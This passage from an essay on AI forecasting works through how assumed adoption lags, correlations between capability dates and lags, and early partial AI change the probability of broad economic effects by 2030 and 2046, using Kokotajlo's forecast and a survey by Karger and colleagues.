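The two forecasters agree completely about when AI will be capable but disagree about the lag before it has an effect. Assuming a two-year lag instead of a ten-year one more than doubles the chance of an effect by 2030, but increases the chance of one by 2046 by less than a third. The choice matters less over twenty years because there is usually time for either lag.

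An effect by 2030 requires both an early capability date and a short lag. If the first forecaster became certain that the capability would arrive in 2028, the chance of an effect by 2030 would rise only to 30%, and the chance by 2046 to 70%. The remaining 30% is the chance of a 25-year lag. Someone who thinks very capable AI might never raise growth much can include that possibility in this 30%, since either way there would be no effect by 2046.

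Kokotajlo's forecast can replace the invented dates. It gives a 27% chance of capability by 2028 and 76% by the beginning of 2037. An effect by 2030 is then about 8% likely with the slower lags and about 19% with the faster ones. An effect by 2046 is roughly 53 to 57% likely with the slower lags and 68 to 78% with the faster ones, depending on how much of his remaining probability falls before 2045. Broad economic effects by 2030 are therefore unlikely even with his early dates, unless the lags are shorter than these, as Kokotajlo's group expects.

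### Problems with the simple calculation

The 2030 figure is much more sensitive to the assumed short lag than the 2046 figure. If that lag is three years instead of two, the first forecaster's 15% for 2030 falls to zero, while the 56% for 2046 doesn't change. If the lag is equally likely to be anything between one and three years, the 15% falls to 7.5%.

The definition of the effect date matters in the same way. Under the three-year threshold, an acceleration that began in 2030 would not count until the end of 2032. A forecaster should say whether "by 2030" refers to the start of the acceleration or the end of the three years. The choice changes a four-year forecast a lot but has little effect on a twenty-year one.

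The formula also uses the same lags for every capability date, but lags and dates may be correlated. Early dates might go with short lags, because very early capability would probably mean that AI had sped up AI research, and such a system might also be good at fitting itself into companies. But early dates might instead go with long lags, because in 2028 there would be fewer data centres, laws would be less up to date and firms would have hardly begun to reorganise, whereas a system that arrived in 2045 would follow two decades of practice with weaker ones.

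A correlation between the capability date and the lag can change the 2030 forecast even if the overall chance of each lag stays the same. Suppose the first forecaster gives a two-year lag a 50% chance after capability in 2028 and a 10% chance after either later date. The overall chance is still 30%, but the chance of an effect by 2030 rises from 15% to 25%. If the two-year lag instead has a 10% chance after 2028 and a 50% chance after either later date, the chance of an effect by 2030 falls to 5%. The 2046 figure stays at 56% as long as the 25-year lag has a 30% chance after each capability date. It isn't clear which way the correlation runs, so a range from 5% to 25% describes the first forecaster's position better than 15% does.

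Companies also start using AI before it reaches the stated capability, which could produce the effect early. The example puts the chance of an effect by 2046 at zero if full capability arrives in 2045, which is almost certainly too low. Computers came close to the threshold in the late 1990s without being able to do most people's jobs, and narrower AI might do the same.

One way to allow for this is to add a second route. Suppose AI that falls short of the stated capability has a 5% chance of causing broad economic effects by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2046, independently of the first route. The chance that at least one route succeeds is one minus the chance that both fail. For the first forecaster, that is 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 = 19% by 2030 and 1 − 0.44 × 0.60 = 74% by 2046. The added probabilities are invented too, but weaker systems have more time to matter by 2046, so leaving them out probably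 biases the longer forecast more.

The most common error is probably to count the lag twice or not at all. Suppose the example's dates of 2028, 2033 and 2045 were forecasts of economic effects, not capabilities. The chance of an effect by 2030 would then be 50%, and adding the slower lags would wrongly cut it to 15%. If the dates are for capabilities but a reader takes them as dates for effects, the reader will report 50% when the answer should be 15%.

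Forecasters can also count part of a lag twice. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI had a capability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Historical lags often include the years it can take to get from a first demonstration to a cheap, reliable system. The tractor's delay, for example, includes the wait for a better tractor if the count starts with the first petrol models. A forecaster who starts from a capability date like the survey's should use the shorter delays, counted from the Farmall or from the settled design.
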